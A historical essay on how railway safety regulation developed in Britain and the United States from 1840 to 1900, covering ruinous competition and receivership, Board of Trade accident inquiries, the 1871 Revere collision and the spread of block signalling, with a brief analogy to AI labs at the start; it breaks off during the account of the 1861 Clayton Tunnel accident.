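# What nineteenth century railway safety regulation shows about safety under ruinous competition

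## How did nineteenth century railways run, and why did so many fail to pay?

Railway safety regulation took shape in Britain and the United States between about 1840 and 1900, while private companies were building most of their networks. The British government began by inspecting new lines and investigating accidents. Later, laws in both countries required brakes that act on vehicles throughout a train. Britain also required signalling that keeps trains a section of track apart, and the United States required couplers that join vehicles without a worker standing between them. The companies that had to pay for this equipment were often poor investments, and many American ones went bankrupt. How far that held back safety is also relevant to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, because they too carry heavy capital costs and compete hard.

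### A journey in about 1850

A passenger going from London to Manchester in 1850 travelled with the London and North Western Railway, a company owned by private shareholders. Andrew Odlyzko (2010) points out in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that British railways raised practically all their capital from private sources, mostly individuals, whereas governments elsewhere helped to finance theirs. Parliament helped by letting each company force landowners to sell. A longer trip might cross several companies' lines, and a clearing house in London then divided the fare among them. Sir Francis Bond Head described the North Western in *Stokers and Pokers* (1849), along with the clearing house and the electric telegraph, both of which were recent.

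Few companies yet used the telegraph to keep trains apart. Most relied on time interval working. After a train left, a railway policeman at the station or junction showed a stop signal for a set time, often five minutes, then a caution signal for a few minutes more, and after that let the next train go at full speed. Nobody at the signal knew whether the first train had cleared the line ahead. If it had broken down, or was a heavy goods train climbing slowly, the next train could catch up with it, and the only protection was a guard walking back along the track with a flag or lamp.

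A driver who saw an obstruction could not stop the train quickly. The tender behind the engine had a hand brake, and he could throw the engine into reverse. If he needed more braking, he whistled to the guards, who screwed down hand brakes in the one or two vehicles where they rode. The other carriages had no brakes that anyone could work while the train was moving, so their weight pushed the train on, and a stop from fifty miles an hour could take half a mile or more. On American freight trains, brakemen walked along the roofs and set the brakes by hand wheel, one car at a time.

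The law required British railway companies to report accidents to the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways. Extracts on the history site The Peel Web list 28 accidents "of a public nature" in the last five months of 1840, with 22 deaths and 131 injuries, and 29 in the whole of 1841, with 24 deaths and 72 injuries. In seventeen accidents in the eight months to April 1841, a train or engine ran into another ahead of it on the same line, which time interval working did not rule out.

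Charles Francis Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) also has chapters on other kinds of accident, such as those involving bridges, drawbridges and oil tanks. It covers "telescoping", in which one carriage drives through the body of the next, and "telegraphic collisions", in which a mistake in telegraphed orders typically made two trains on a single track collide head-on.

### Fixed costs and ruinous competition

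Running a train was cheap compared with building the line. Companies borrowed to buy land, dig cuttings and lay rails, and the interest was a fixed cost, meaning it did not fall when traffic fell. Repair costs were also largely fixed, because sleepers rot and embankments slip however few trains pass. Coal, train crews' wages and loading labour were the main costs that varied with traffic.

In *Railroad Transportation* (1885), the American economist Arthur Hadley worked through an example of two such lines competing. His imaginary railway carries 100,000 tons of freight a month at 25 cents a ton, earning $25,000. It spends $10,000 on running the trains and handling the freight, $5,000 on repairs and general expenses, and $10,000 on interest. Then a second company builds a parallel line and charges 20 cents. The old line must match that rate or lose the business, and further cuts bring the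 rate down to 15 cents and then 11. The table shows the old line's monthly finances at each rate, under the generous assumption that it keeps all its traffic.

| Rate per ton | Receipts | Left after running trains | Left after repairs as well | Shortfall once interest falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | none |
| 20 cents | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
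| 15 cents | $15,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 11 cents | $11,000 | $1,000 | –$4,000 | $14,000 |
| Refuses the freight | $0 | $0 | –$5,000 | $15,000 |

A railway that spends 10 cents to move a ton of freight, and another 15 cents a ton on interest and repairs, loses 14 cents a ton if it charges 11. Refusing the freight would lose it 15 cents a ton, because it must still pay for interest and repairs while a rival carries the goods. It therefore loses less by carrying freight at any rate above 10 cents than by turning it away.

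In practice the two lines would share the business, which makes things worse. Carrying 50,000 tons each at 15 cents a ton, each would take in $7,500 and spend $5,000 on running trains. That would leave $2,500 towards $5,000 of repairs, and nothing for interest. A manager in that position will put off whatever he can, and safety equipment might be among the first things he postpones.

This is ruinous competition, in which prices in an industry with high fixed costs fall towards running costs, so that firms cannot recover their capital. Hadley contrasted it with rivalry between shopkeepers. A grocer whose neighbour sells below cost can stop selling for a time, since most of his expenses stop too, and wait for the neighbour to run out of money. Railways could not do this. Nor did bankruptcy remove them, because the track remained, and a line that had stopped paying interest could undercut one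 that still paid it. Hadley called the bankrupt road "a more reckless and irresponsible competitor".

### Overbuilding in Britain

In Britain, surplus mileage like Hadley's second line came largely from investment booms. During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, the new railway Parliament authorised each year rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, by Odlyzko's count. It then fell to 1,354 miles in 1847 and 8 by 1850. Companies never built some of these lines, but they built enough that spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the whole national government budget was about £50 million.

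Share prices fell while construction continued. Charlotte Brontë, who held stock in the York and North Midland Railway, wrote at the end of 1849 that £50 shares which had once reached £120 were down to £20, and that she doubted there would be a dividend that half-year. The companies kept spending because they had already put so much money into the lines that finishing one for a small return looked better than abandoning it for none. This is Hadley's reasoning applied to a half-built railway. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country as engineering, but said that "commercially, they are great failures".

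Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand could not support the planned network, and ignored them for years. An earlier boom in the 1830s, about half the size, had seemed to collapse but later proved profitable, so investors who had heard the sceptics before had some reason to discount them. Other economists dispute that investors were irrational, finding that dividends, growth and risk explain the share prices of the 1840s well enough. The dispute is about what buyers could have known at the time, not about how much track the companies laid or how badly most investors did.

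Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, were less positive about the Mania than its usual defenders, who say that Britain got its railways whatever the shareholders lost, when Harford (2025) consulted them for *Are bubbles good, actually?* The losses did not put investors off for long. According to Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, opaque accounting and looser government regulation helped a further boom in that decade add about as much mileage as the Mania had. The London, Chatham and Dover Railway, which became insolvent in 1866, had kept such irregular books that Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, could not establish how much its investors had paid in.

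### Rate wars and pools in the United States

American overbuilding led to price wars, above all between Chicago and the Atlantic ports, where five independent trunk lines eventually competed for Chicago's business. Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908) describes the conflict through the history of one of these lines, the Baltimore and Ohio, which reached Chicago in 1874 and immediately quarrelled with the Pennsylvania Railroad over access to New York.

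The rate for grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents per hundred pounds in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875. The lines reached an agreement that December, but it collapsed within months, and the published rate fell from 45 cents at the start of March 1876 to 20 cents on 5 May. In 1881 it fell as low as 12½ cents. In February 1885 the nominal rate was 25 cents, but shippers were paying as little as 8 or 10. Passenger fares fell too. The fare from Chicago to Baltimore dropped from $19 to $9 in the first of these rate wars, and in 1884 the Pennsylvania Railroad was carrying immigrants from New York to Chicago for a dollar each.

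Albert Fink, who administered the trunk lines' pool, testified in 1879 that 15 cents just covered the cost of hauling the grain, and in 1885 he put the figure at 20 cents with general expenses included. So the lowest rates were below even the floor in Hadley's example. Part of the reason may be that some trains were going east anyway. During the rate-cutting of 1879 the Baltimore and Ohio repeatedly hauled empty cars back from Chicago, and carrying grain in a car that would otherwise run empty costs much less than the average. The railways were probably also fighting each other, with each side accepting losses for a while in the hope of better terms.

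Hadley thought that such contests could end only in combination. The companies could agree to hold their rates, or they could form a pool, dividing the territory, traffic or earnings between them. Agreements on rates alone seldom lasted, because each company gained by secretly cutting its own rates and was hard to catch. Pools were harder to negotiate but easier to police. American courts generally refused to enforce such contracts, while governments on the European continent recognised them and sometimes joined them through their own state railways.

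The trunk lines made agreements in 1875, 1877, 1878 and 1882, and rate cutting resumed after each one. They set up a more elaborate pool after the rate war of 1884 and 1885, but Congress outlawed pooling in 1887. By July 1888, during another rate war over meat and livestock, the published charge for cattle from Chicago to New York was 5½ cents per hundred pounds.

High rates also caused trouble, because they attracted new builders. Hadley's examples were the "Nickel Plate" line, which duplicated the Lake Shore railway, and the West Shore, which duplicated the New York Central. An established company could fight a parallel road or let it into the pool, but either way the same traffic had to support two sets of track. Hadley concluded that parallel roads wrecked profits without permanently lowering rates.

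Outsiders could miss the damage for a long time. The Baltimore and Ohio paid dividends of about 8 to 10 per cent through almost all of the rate wars, once in stock instead of cash. By Daggett's reconstruction, the company put nearly $56 million into the property over the same decade, $37 million of it from new bonds. It got 313 miles of line and a rise in net earnings that disappeared the following year. Fixed charges rose from 16 per cent of net earnings in 1874 to 63 per cent in 1884, and later to 89 per cent. The dividend fell to 8 per cent in 1886, 4 per cent in 1887 and nothing in 1888. The new management then wrote off half of the company's celebrated accumulated surplus.

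### Receivership after 1893

American companies were exposed to this kind of failure because they had borrowed so much. Ripley (1915) explains in *Railroads* that capital was scarce in a country still opening up its land. Much of the money came from Europe, which by one estimate held $375 million of American railway securities in 1876. The first lines had sold stock, and a company can skip a dividend on stock without defaulting. Later lines relied more and more on mortgage bonds, and a company that misses an interest payment on a bond is in default.

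When a company defaulted, a court could appoint a receiver to run it. Ripley explains that the receiver acted for all the parties, including the public, which had a right to uninterrupted service. Trains kept running while the creditors worked out a reorganisation, exchanging their old securities for new ones that the earnings could support. Receivers could also raise cash by issuing their own certificates, and Hadley mentions that bankrupt roads paid for repairs this way. Some insolvent railways therefore still had money for their track.

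The panic of 1893 set off the largest wave of these failures. By Daggett's figures, courts took over more than 27,000 miles of line that year, with a capitalisation of almost $2 billion. At the end of the year the business weekly Bradstreet's estimated that receivers held 24 per cent of the country's railway mileage and 22 per cent of its railway capitalisation in stocks and bonds, including roads that had failed in earlier years. The Baltimore and Ohio went into receivership in 1896. According to *Interesting R. R. Figures*, a newspaper summary of federal statistics, receivers were still running 151 roads in June of that year. Between 1894 and 1898 creditors forced the sale of more than 40,000 miles of line.

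### Did the railways run at a loss?

People often say that these railways ran at a loss, which can mean three different things. A railway makes an operating loss when its receipts do not cover the cost of running trains and maintaining the track. A railway that covers those costs may still be unable to pay the interest on its bonds, which is what sent American companies into receivership. Or it may pay its lenders in full but leave its owners with less than they might have earned elsewhere.

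Company-wide operating losses seem to have been fairly uncommon among the large lines, even in bad years. The Baltimore and Ohio had net income of almost $5 million in 1887, the year before it stopped its dividend. *Our Railways*, the Ann Arbor Register's summary of a federal report for the year to June 1895, reports that about 70 per cent of American railway stock paid no dividend, but only about 17 per cent of funded debt (long-term bonds) paid no interest. Bond interest normally comes out of what remains after operating costs, so these figures also suggest that operating losses were fairly uncommon across the industry.

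Companies could fake profits. Hadley describes the most common trick, which was to charge repairs to the construction account, borrow to pay for them, and distribute the money saved as dividends. A line could therefore pay dividends for a few years without covering its upkeep. He thought the warning sign was spending on repairs that shrank year after year while new construction and short-term debt grew. Some of the positive earnings on record were probably produced this way, but nobody can now say how many.

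British companies were in much less trouble. Mitchell and colleagues rebuilt the accounts of fifteen major companies and calculated the return on their total capital, both shares and debt, before interest. The five-year average fell from 5.11 per cent around 1872 to 4.29 per cent around 1893, then recovered slightly to 4.46 per cent around 1910. Measured against what the companies had actually spent on their lines, the return started at 5.63 per cent and did not reach its low of 4.51 per cent until 1903. Earlier estimates by Arnold and McCartney are lower, ending at 3.54 per cent in 1912, but they appear to include capital that existed only on paper. In 1897 and 1898 the Midland Railway raised the nominal value of its capital from £100 million to £168 million by exchanging old securities for new ones, and less than £5 million of the increase was real investment. Dividing profit by the inflated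 total makes the return look lower than it was.

From the mid-1870s these returns were generally below the cost of capital, the return that investors could reasonably require for the risk. That was a failure, and it would have discouraged anyone from building the network again, but the companies were far from insolvent. Shareholders did not do badly for most of the period. Ordinary shares in the fifteen companies returned an average of 6.7 per cent a year after inflation between 1870 and 1897, and little or nothing after that.

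British and American railways earned more similar returns than their outcomes suggest. Daggett puts the Baltimore and Ohio's income in 1887 at about 4 per cent of the money invested in it, close to the British average in its worst years. (The comparison is rough, since the investment figure includes a surplus that the company soon wrote down.) But the Baltimore and Ohio had promised more of its income to lenders than a British company like the Midland had. Bonds made up nearly three quarters of its securities in 1887. Before its paper exchange, the Midland had £28.8 million of debentures, the British equivalent, in a capital of about £100 million. A fall in earnings that would have reduced the Midland's dividend could therefore put the Baltimore and Ohio into receivership.

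Price competition was also weaker in Britain. Crafts, Mills and Mulatu's *Total factor productivity growth on Britain's railways, 1852-1912* describes an industry of collusion and high barriers to entry, and finds evidence of managerial failure in some companies. A British company might face a rival on the way to Scotland or Manchester, but its rates were unlikely to halve in two months. Mitchell and colleagues think companies became too comfortable. By the end of the century the typical company's costs were about 10 per cent higher than necessary, and in 1897 better control of operating costs alone could more or less have restored the profits of the 1870s. By 1910 the companies had removed much of that waste, but returns were still low, partly because an Act of 1894 had in effect stopped them from raising freight charges as their costs rose.

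The term "ruinous competition" therefore fits the American trunk lines of the 1870s and 1880s well, but fits late Victorian Britain rather badly. British companies had overbuilt and earned little on their capital, yet lenders trusted them. Around the early 1870s, railway securities made up about a quarter of everything quoted on the London Stock Exchange apart from British government debt, and Acts of 1889 and 1893 allowed trustees to invest trust money in them. In the 1890s the debentures of the leading companies yielded only slightly more than government bonds, so these companies could borrow almost as cheaply as the state.

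## What could accident inquiries achieve without power to compel?

The British government began supervising railway safety in 1840, but for almost fifty years it had no general power to require signals or brakes on lines already in operation. It could inspect, ask questions and publish the answers. It could also delay the opening of new works, a power that officials learned to use effectively.

### The inspectors and their powers

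The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let the Board of Trade appoint inspectors, who could enter any railway and examine its works, stations, engines and carriages. These officers became the Railway Inspectorate. Companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line. They also had to send the Board figures on their traffic and charges, and report every accident that caused personal injury. But the Board could not stop a new line from opening, even if an inspector thought it dangerous.

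Parliament filled that gap with the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*. If an inspector reported that opening a new passenger line would endanger the public because the works were incomplete or the arrangements for running it were inadequate, the Board could postpone the opening for up to a month at a time until the inspector was satisfied. A company that opened anyway forfeited £20 a day. Companies also had to report within 48 hours any accident that seriously injured a member of the public, and the Board could demand returns of serious accidents in which nobody was hurt. Courts could not use these accident returns as evidence, presumably because companies would otherwise have kept quiet for fear of being sued.

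Nearly all the inspectors came from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps, according to Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*, a reference page on a railway history site. Joshua Coddington had worked on the Ordnance Survey in Ireland and on dockyard defences in Bermuda before he became an inspector in 1844. Charles Hutchinson had taught fortification. Soldiers were at least independent of the companies. The 1840 Act disqualified anyone who had been a railway director or officer within the past year, which must have excluded many of the people who knew most about running trains. Inspectors could still leave to work for the companies. Several attempts were made to recruit Coddington, and after three years he left to manage the Caledonian Railway, which guaranteed him the post for ten years.

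Some railwaymen thought the inspectors were amateurs. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the engineer and railway promoter Henry Robertson told the Commons in 1886 that a new officer might come straight from running a dock in Malta and would learn the business only "after blundering for a short time". Some inspectors stayed long enough to learn it very well. Hutchinson served from 1867 to 1895 and conducted 1,100 accident inquiries and 6,500 inspections of railways and tramways, about 40 inquiries and 230 inspections a year.

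### How an inquiry ran

Inspectors investigated accidents long before a statute set out how they should do it. Coddington reported on one at Jarrow in 1846. ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a history by the present-day regulator, dates the formal power to investigate to 1871.

The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* required a company to notify the Board, by the earliest practicable post, of any accident that killed or injured anyone, including workers. The company also had to report any collision involving a passenger train and any derailment of a passenger train, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Board could add other kinds of accident likely to cause injury to the list. It could then send an inspector, who could enter the premises, summon and question the company's staff, and demand books and papers.

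For serious cases the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, with witnesses on oath. It did this after the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, according to *Relevant legislation* (2026), a guide to the law behind that inquiry. Byles (1910), a railway signal engineer, writes in the textbook *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* that the Board usually chose a less formal inquiry. In both kinds, the investigator reported on the causes and circumstances of the accident, and the Board had to publish the report.

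A good report covered much more than the last person's mistake. On 2 September 1870, four excursion trains were returning from a military review at Penrith when the fourth ran into the third at Penruddock, injuring 113 people. The inspector, Captain Henry Tyler, whose findings Adams quotes, found that some of the guards were stand-ins with no experience of the line or the job, and that at least one driver or fireman was drunk. A horse-box wider than the van behind it hid the third train's side lamps. Nobody had made special arrangements to protect three trains standing at one small station, and the staff had ignored the rules for telegraphing trains forward.

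An inspector could at least put working hours and missing equipment on record, while criminal courts tended to focus on one man. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP who took up railway safety in the 1880s, complained that inquest juries repeatedly returned manslaughter verdicts against signalmen and drivers, some of them exhausted by long hours, and that no one had ever heard of a director standing trial.

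The 1871 Act provided that no inspector should "exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Inspectors' recommendations therefore had no legal force, and Channing said that their only weight with the companies was "their inherent reasonableness". In 1910, Byles found that the Board still could not make a company adopt a recommendation unless the company was already breaking some other law.

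### Recommendations and returns

Sometimes explaining an accident was enough to change practice. The weight of the operating rod held signal arms of the period at danger, so if the rod broke, the arm could move to "all right" by itself. After a mishap of this kind in about 1886, companies began fitting arms weighted to stay at danger whatever happened to the rod, and the Board later required them on new works. Byles gives a similar example involving points. When an express had an accident at Wigan in 1873, opponents of working points from a distant signal box blamed the new method, but the accident led to a lock that kept the points from moving under a train.

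Other recommendations had no effect for years. In 1857 the Board sent the companies a circular about trains on which passengers had no way to alert the crew. It had counted 26 accidents since the start of 1854 that an alarm would probably have prevented or made less serious. According to Adams, the companies did nothing. The Board tried again in July 1864, three weeks after the murder of a passenger, Briggs, in a railway carriage had alarmed the public, and again they did nothing. In 1868 Parliament required trains that ran twenty miles or more without stopping to give passengers a way to alert the crew.

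Even after a legal duty had put communication cords on trains, they often worked badly. Adams reprints a newspaper story from 1878 in which a prisoner dived out of a carriage window near Sheffield and hung by one foot for two miles, while passengers pulled the cord without effect. In 1886 Sir Joseph Pease, speaking for railway directors, admitted that the cord still did not meet the Board's requirements.

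Adams thought that companies responded to deaths more than to arguments, and that an accident that killed nobody was "wholly barren of results". Channing's example from Fife suggests that even fatal accidents could fail to make a company act. An inspector reporting on an accident at Cowdenbeath in 1882 wrote that the Board had repeatedly and urgently pressed the North British Railway to adopt the block system on its Fife branches. (The block system divides a line into sections and, in its absolute form, admits only one train to a section at a time.) Repeated fatal accidents had followed. Channing did not know whether the company had complied by 1886, but asked why, even if it had, the public should have had to wait for "the repetition of disasters".

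Parliament also made every company report what equipment it had. An Act of 1873 required returns showing how much of each railway had interlocking, a mechanism that prevents signals and points from being set in conflict. The returns also covered the mileage worked on the block system and the method of working single lines. An Act of 1878 required similar figures on continuous brakes, including their failures in service. Byles thought that the signalling returns were meant to measure progress and possibly also to put pressure on the slower companies, which shareholders and journalists could now identify.

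The pressure depended on the figures being true. Channing told the Commons on 19 May 1886 that they were "untrustworthy" when compared with the Board's own accident reports. He said several important lines reported absolute block working but let trains into occupied sections under a "warning arrangement" or with caution tickets. At Chester two excursion trains had collided on converging tracks after signalmen let both approach in this way. The rules of the Railway Clearing House, the companies' joint body, also allowed goods trains to shunt past a signal box into a section that was not clear.

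His worst case was the Somerset and Dorset Railway, a single-track line where a mistake could cause a head-on collision. The company had told the Board that it used absolute block and the train staff, a token that a driver must carry before entering a section. After a fatal accident in February 1886, it emerged that an official in Bath had been arranging by telegraph where trains would pass. Pease did not dispute the facts, but replied that this was a poor line which had never paid a dividend and did not represent the country's railways.

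Channing chose his examples to support a bill, so they do not show what share of the returns was wrong. They do suggest that figures on working methods deserve more distrust than figures on equipment. Anyone could count the carriages fitted with a brake, but whether a line worked on the absolute block depended on what signalmen did every day, under pressure to keep traffic moving, and the Board did not routinely check that. An inquiry could expose a false return, as one did in Somerset, but only after an accident.

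### The Revere collision and the Massachusetts commission

The best evidence for publicity comes from Massachusetts, where Adams was a railroad commissioner for ten years. The state commission also relied on investigating and reporting rather than giving orders. Adams wrote that one of his great aims in office had been to use accident reports to bring four inventions into general use: the Westinghouse brake (a continuous brake worked by compressed air), the Miller platform (a carriage-end design that made telescoping less likely), interlocking, and electric signals.

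His chance came on 26 August 1871, when an express ran into a local train at Revere, outside Boston, and killed 29 people. Both trains belonged to the Eastern Railroad, which had two nearly parallel routes between Everett and Lynn. American Heritage attributes this to earlier overbuilding and mergers. In the last week of August, with crowds heading for the beaches, two camp meetings and a military muster, the company was running 192 trains a day on a timetable meant for 152. Of its 115 miles of line, 93 were single track, and it did not use the telegraph to direct trains.

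That evening a locomotive broke down at Lynn. Under the company's rules, a train bound for the branch had to wait at Everett junction until the train from Lynn had come off the branch, and there was no siding to wait in. The man who usually worked the junction moved waiting trains out of the way, but he was off sick and his substitute followed the rule. Trains backed up on the main line, among them the local and, behind it, the Portland express. When the line cleared, the local's conductor left without checking his watch, so he did not realise that his train was now running in the express's time. The express driver saw the tail lights of a branch train disappear and thought nothing else was ahead of him.

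The express's engineer saw the local's dim lamps at Revere when he was about 800 feet away. The express had only hand brakes and the rails were wet, so it was still going about ten miles an hour when it hit the local's crowded last carriage. Escaping steam and burning lamp oil caused many of the deaths.

The public first looked for culprits. The reformer Wendell Phillips called the accident "deliberate murder", and the politician Benjamin Butler wanted to pay engine drivers more, although a conductor had made the immediate mistake. One speaker declared that such an accident could not happen in Europe. Adams could answer him from the published British reports, which recorded 61 collisions of the same type in the year the speaker had been travelling there.

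The official investigation found that the Eastern was not unusually backward, which was more useful than finding a culprit. The commissioners later learned that on one of the state's main railways, a station-master told each driver how many minutes ahead the previous train was by holding up that many fingers. A veteran superintendent protested against the English block system, which Adams says the man knew absolutely nothing about. Adams concluded that any one of a dozen ordinary precautions would have prevented the collision, including a Westinghouse brake on the express or a reflecting lamp on the local.

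At the time of the accident, only the Boston and Providence had adopted the Westinghouse brake and the Miller platform to any extent. Managers objected that their own brakes and carriages were better, but they then bought the new ones. The state's returns show that adoption spread quickly.

| Equipment on Massachusetts railways | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives with train brakes | 93 in 1872 | 313 in 1874 |
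| Cars with train brakes | 415 in 1872 | 997 in 1874 |
| Cars with Miller platforms | 778 of 1,548 in 1873 | 1,685 of 1,792 in 1878 |

By 1877 the commissioners described the train brake as generally adopted. They pointed out that the only passenger killed through no fault of his own in the previous two years and eight months had died because a company had not fitted the brake to all its passenger stock. Between Revere and the next major accident, at Wollaston in 1878, the state's railways carried about 230 million passengers, two of whom died from causes beyond their control.

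Adams was judging his own campaign, and he gave most of the credit to the disaster. The courts also held American companies strictly to account, so fear of damages may have influenced the companies as much as the commission's reports did. Still, the change was quick and nearly complete, and no one had ordered it. It probably helped that a company could fit brakes and platforms a few cars at a time, and that outsiders could count them.

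On signalling, however, Adams wrote eight years after Revere that knowledge of the block system was still not widespread, even among railway managers. The Old Colony Railroad had fitted automatic signals to part of its line near Boston but left out a switch near Wollaston, where it expected little danger. In 1878 train hands mishandled that switch, causing an accident that cost the company more than $300,000.

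### The power to delay an opening

The Board of Trade could postpone the opening of a new line, a means of pressure that Adams does not claim for his commission. A finished line earned nothing until it opened, while interest on the money that built it was already falling due, so even a month's delay could be expensive. Inspectors told companies beforehand what they would expect to find, and the Board later put these requirements into a standing memorandum. The Board asked only for equipment that the leading railways had already proved. Byles thought the memorandum did most good among the smaller and less progressive companies, which learned from it what good practice was.

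The 1871 Act extended the power to any new station, junction or level crossing on an existing passenger line, so a busy company that was always rebuilding had to satisfy the inspectors repeatedly. The inspectors could also make their approval depend on a promise about how the company would work the line. The Board allowed single lines to open, for example, if the directors undertook to use one of three approved methods. Channing believed that no court would enforce such an undertaking, and the Somerset and Dorset shows how unreliable a company's promise might be.

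When a company asked Parliament for additional powers, the Board sometimes held matters up until the company agreed to improvements on its old lines as well as the new works. Anthony Mundella, President of the Board of Trade in 1886, described two railways that ran side by side, one well equipped and the other "as badly equipped as it could possibly be". The second paid no dividend, had no interlocking and kept having accidents. Mundella's predecessor, Joseph Chamberlain, could do nothing about it until the company applied for further powers, and then he made interlocking a condition.

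Channing accepted that this had been useful but disliked a department working "by stratagem and obstruction" when Parliament could have given it the authority. The method also could not reach a company that was building nothing and asking for nothing, and companies short of money were the most likely to be in that position. Byles describes the result as a curious anomaly, in which new branches opened with every modern safeguard while some older lines with far more traffic had none, even where the lack of them had already caused an accident.

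### Persuasion or compulsion

Channing's bill of 1886 would have let the Board order interlocking, continuous brakes and other improvements on existing lines. A Royal Commission had already recommended wider powers in 1877, and Chamberlain had put them in a government bill in 1884. Nobody in the debate opposed a second reading, but several speakers thought the central proposal was a mistake.

Robertson put the objection most fully. He said that companies were responsible for safety and that if officials decided how to run a railway, its managers would no longer be answerable for the result. Edward Stanhope, a Conservative, feared that dividing responsibility would also discourage invention and freeze existing designs. J. C. Bolton, connected with the Caledonian, observed that the Board's officers changed their minds and that new officers made new demands. Mundella shared part of this worry,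 although the bill would have enlarged his own department. He warned the House against transferring directors' responsibilities to the Board, and he particularly did not want to choose between rival couplings.

Channing and Bolton disagreed about how heavily accidents weighed on the companies' finances. Channing calculated that compensation for injuries cost them at most a halfpenny per train mile, out of running costs of at least thirty pence. Bolton answered that a single recent accident had cost the Caledonian £55,000, equal to about 1 per cent of dividend, on a train whose fares came to about £10. Both could be right, because compensation was a small expense on average but a heavy one for a company that had just had a disaster. A manager who expected to avoid one could ignore the expense.

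The law already divided responsibility before the bill. Inspectors had been approving new lines since 1842, and approval did carry the risk that Robertson described. Hutchinson inspected the Tay Bridge before it opened and wrote that he would have liked to see how it behaved with a train crossing in a high wind. The bridge fell in a gale in 1879 with a train on it. But if official approval weakened a company's sense of duty, that was also a reason to stop inspecting new lines, which no one in the debate proposed. Stanhope's fear about invention seems to have been exaggerated. When the Board eventually ordered companies to adopt the block system, Byles notes, it did not define one for double lines and let the companies choose their own apparatus.

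The companies had a stronger case when they said that most of them already did what the bill demanded. Mundella reported block working on 9,583 of the country's 10,479 miles of double track at the end of 1885, or about 91 per cent, though the figure presumably came from the returns that Channing distrusted. Injuries to passengers in train accidents had fallen from 1,613 in 1874 to 435 in 1885. Inquiries surely contributed to this, but so did growing traffic, which made better signalling useful regardless of any inquiry, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. The lines still without block working included those where years of advice had failed. Mundella said that these lines were very poor and would struggle to raise the money.

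Railway workers had gained much less from the system. By Mundella's count, 6,584 of them had died in the past eleven years, about 600 a year, mostly outside the train accidents that filled the inspectors' reports. Tyler had written about these deaths while he was an inspector. He rejected the usual explanation that the men were reckless, and recommended safer couplings and more room to work between tracks. The 1871 Act required notice of injury to "any person whomsoever", which seems to have allowed inquiries into such cases, but ORR dates the inspectors' power to investigate staff accidents to 1900.

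The Commons sent the bill to a select committee. Parliament did not give the Board power to order block working, interlocking and continuous brakes on existing passenger lines until 1889, after a runaway train at Armagh killed dozens of people, many of them children.

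## How did block signalling spread, and did it pay for itself?

British companies had installed the block system on more than nine tenths of their double track before Parliament acted in 1889. Many had argued against it for years. The busier ones seem to have changed their minds partly because of accidents and the inspectors' advice, but also because they found that the system let them run more trains on the same rails. American companies, which mostly had fewer trains and longer distances between stations, adopted it much later.

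### From minutes to miles

Suppose a goods train passes a station at 20 miles an hour and breaks down three miles further on, nine minutes later, where the signalman cannot see it. By then, under time interval working, he has shown danger for five minutes and caution for almost four. A minute later he clears his signal and an express goes by at 45 miles an hour. The goods guard is walking back with a red flag, but at three miles an hour he has covered only about 400 yards when the express reaches him. In trials in 1876, a similar train needed 800 yards or more to stop from 40 to 45 miles an hour, so unless the driver sees the flag from a long way off, he will hit the goods train.

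A longer interval makes such a collision less likely but does not rule it out. Tyler's report on a later accident, *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, cites a collision at Straffan in Ireland that killed 15 people. A passenger train had broken down on a line that was straight for three miles, and a goods train half an hour behind still ran into it. The evening was misty, and the driver and the guard each blamed the other.

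The block system uses a length of track instead of a number of minutes. Imagine two signal boxes, A and B, with a telegraph between them. Each signalman has a bell for sending coded messages and a needle that shows the state of the line. A train going from A to B passes through these steps, some of which Railway Wonders of the World (2016) describes:

1. The signalman at A "offers" the train to B with a bell code, which also tells B what kind of train it is.
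2. If the last train has left the section and the line at B is clear, the signalman at B "accepts" the new one and sets the needle to "line clear". Otherwise the train waits at A.
3. The signalman at A clears his signal. As the train passes, he sends "train entering section" and puts the signal back to danger, and B sets the needle to "train on line".
4. When the train passes B, the signalman there checks that it has a lamp on its last vehicle. If the lamp is missing, part of the train may still be in the section. If it is there, he sends "train out of section", and A can offer another train.

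In the example above, the station would never have received "train out of section" for the goods train, so the express would have waited.

This is the absolute form. Under permissive working, a signalman may let a second train into an occupied section after warning its driver. That keeps slow goods trains moving, but the second driver must again look out for the train ahead. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1907), the federal body that regulated American railways, did not consider permissive working to be block signalling, strictly speaking.

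Between signal boxes, the main danger is one train catching up with another. At a junction, a driver may also get a clear signal when the points are set wrongly or another train is crossing his path. Byles repeats a story that around 1846 a policeman at Watford, tired of running between signals, attached a wire to one so that he could work it from near his hut. Other stations copied him and brought their signal levers together, but the points still had separate levers beside the track, so a man in a hurry might clear the signal first and then forget to set the points.

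Interlocking removed that risk. The first interlocking frame, installed at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London in 1856, had the signal and points levers side by side. Locks between the levers stop the signalman from clearing a signal until he has set the points for that route, and then hold the points in place until he returns the signal to danger.

### Clayton Tunnel, 1861

The South Eastern Railway introduced a simple form of absolute block in 1851, using bells and a written register of trains. Greenwich Industrial History (2020) reports that it improved safety considerably but that few other railways seem to have copied it. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway used the block system on the roughly 20 miles of line it shared with the South Eastern, between London and Reigate. On its other 33 miles to Brighton, it relied on a five-minute interval between trains, except in Clayton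 Tunnel, which was about a mile and a quarter long. There, a signalman at each end telegraphed the other when a train entered or left.

On Sunday 25 August 1861, three late trains left Brighton for London within about seven minutes, although the rules required five-minute gaps. An automatic signal near the south end of the tunnel failed to turn to danger when the first train passed. Killick, the signalman there, had not yet corrected it when the second train ran past three minutes later. He rushed out of his hut with a red flag, which the second train's driver saw just as he was entering the tunnel. The driver stopped inside and then began backing out.

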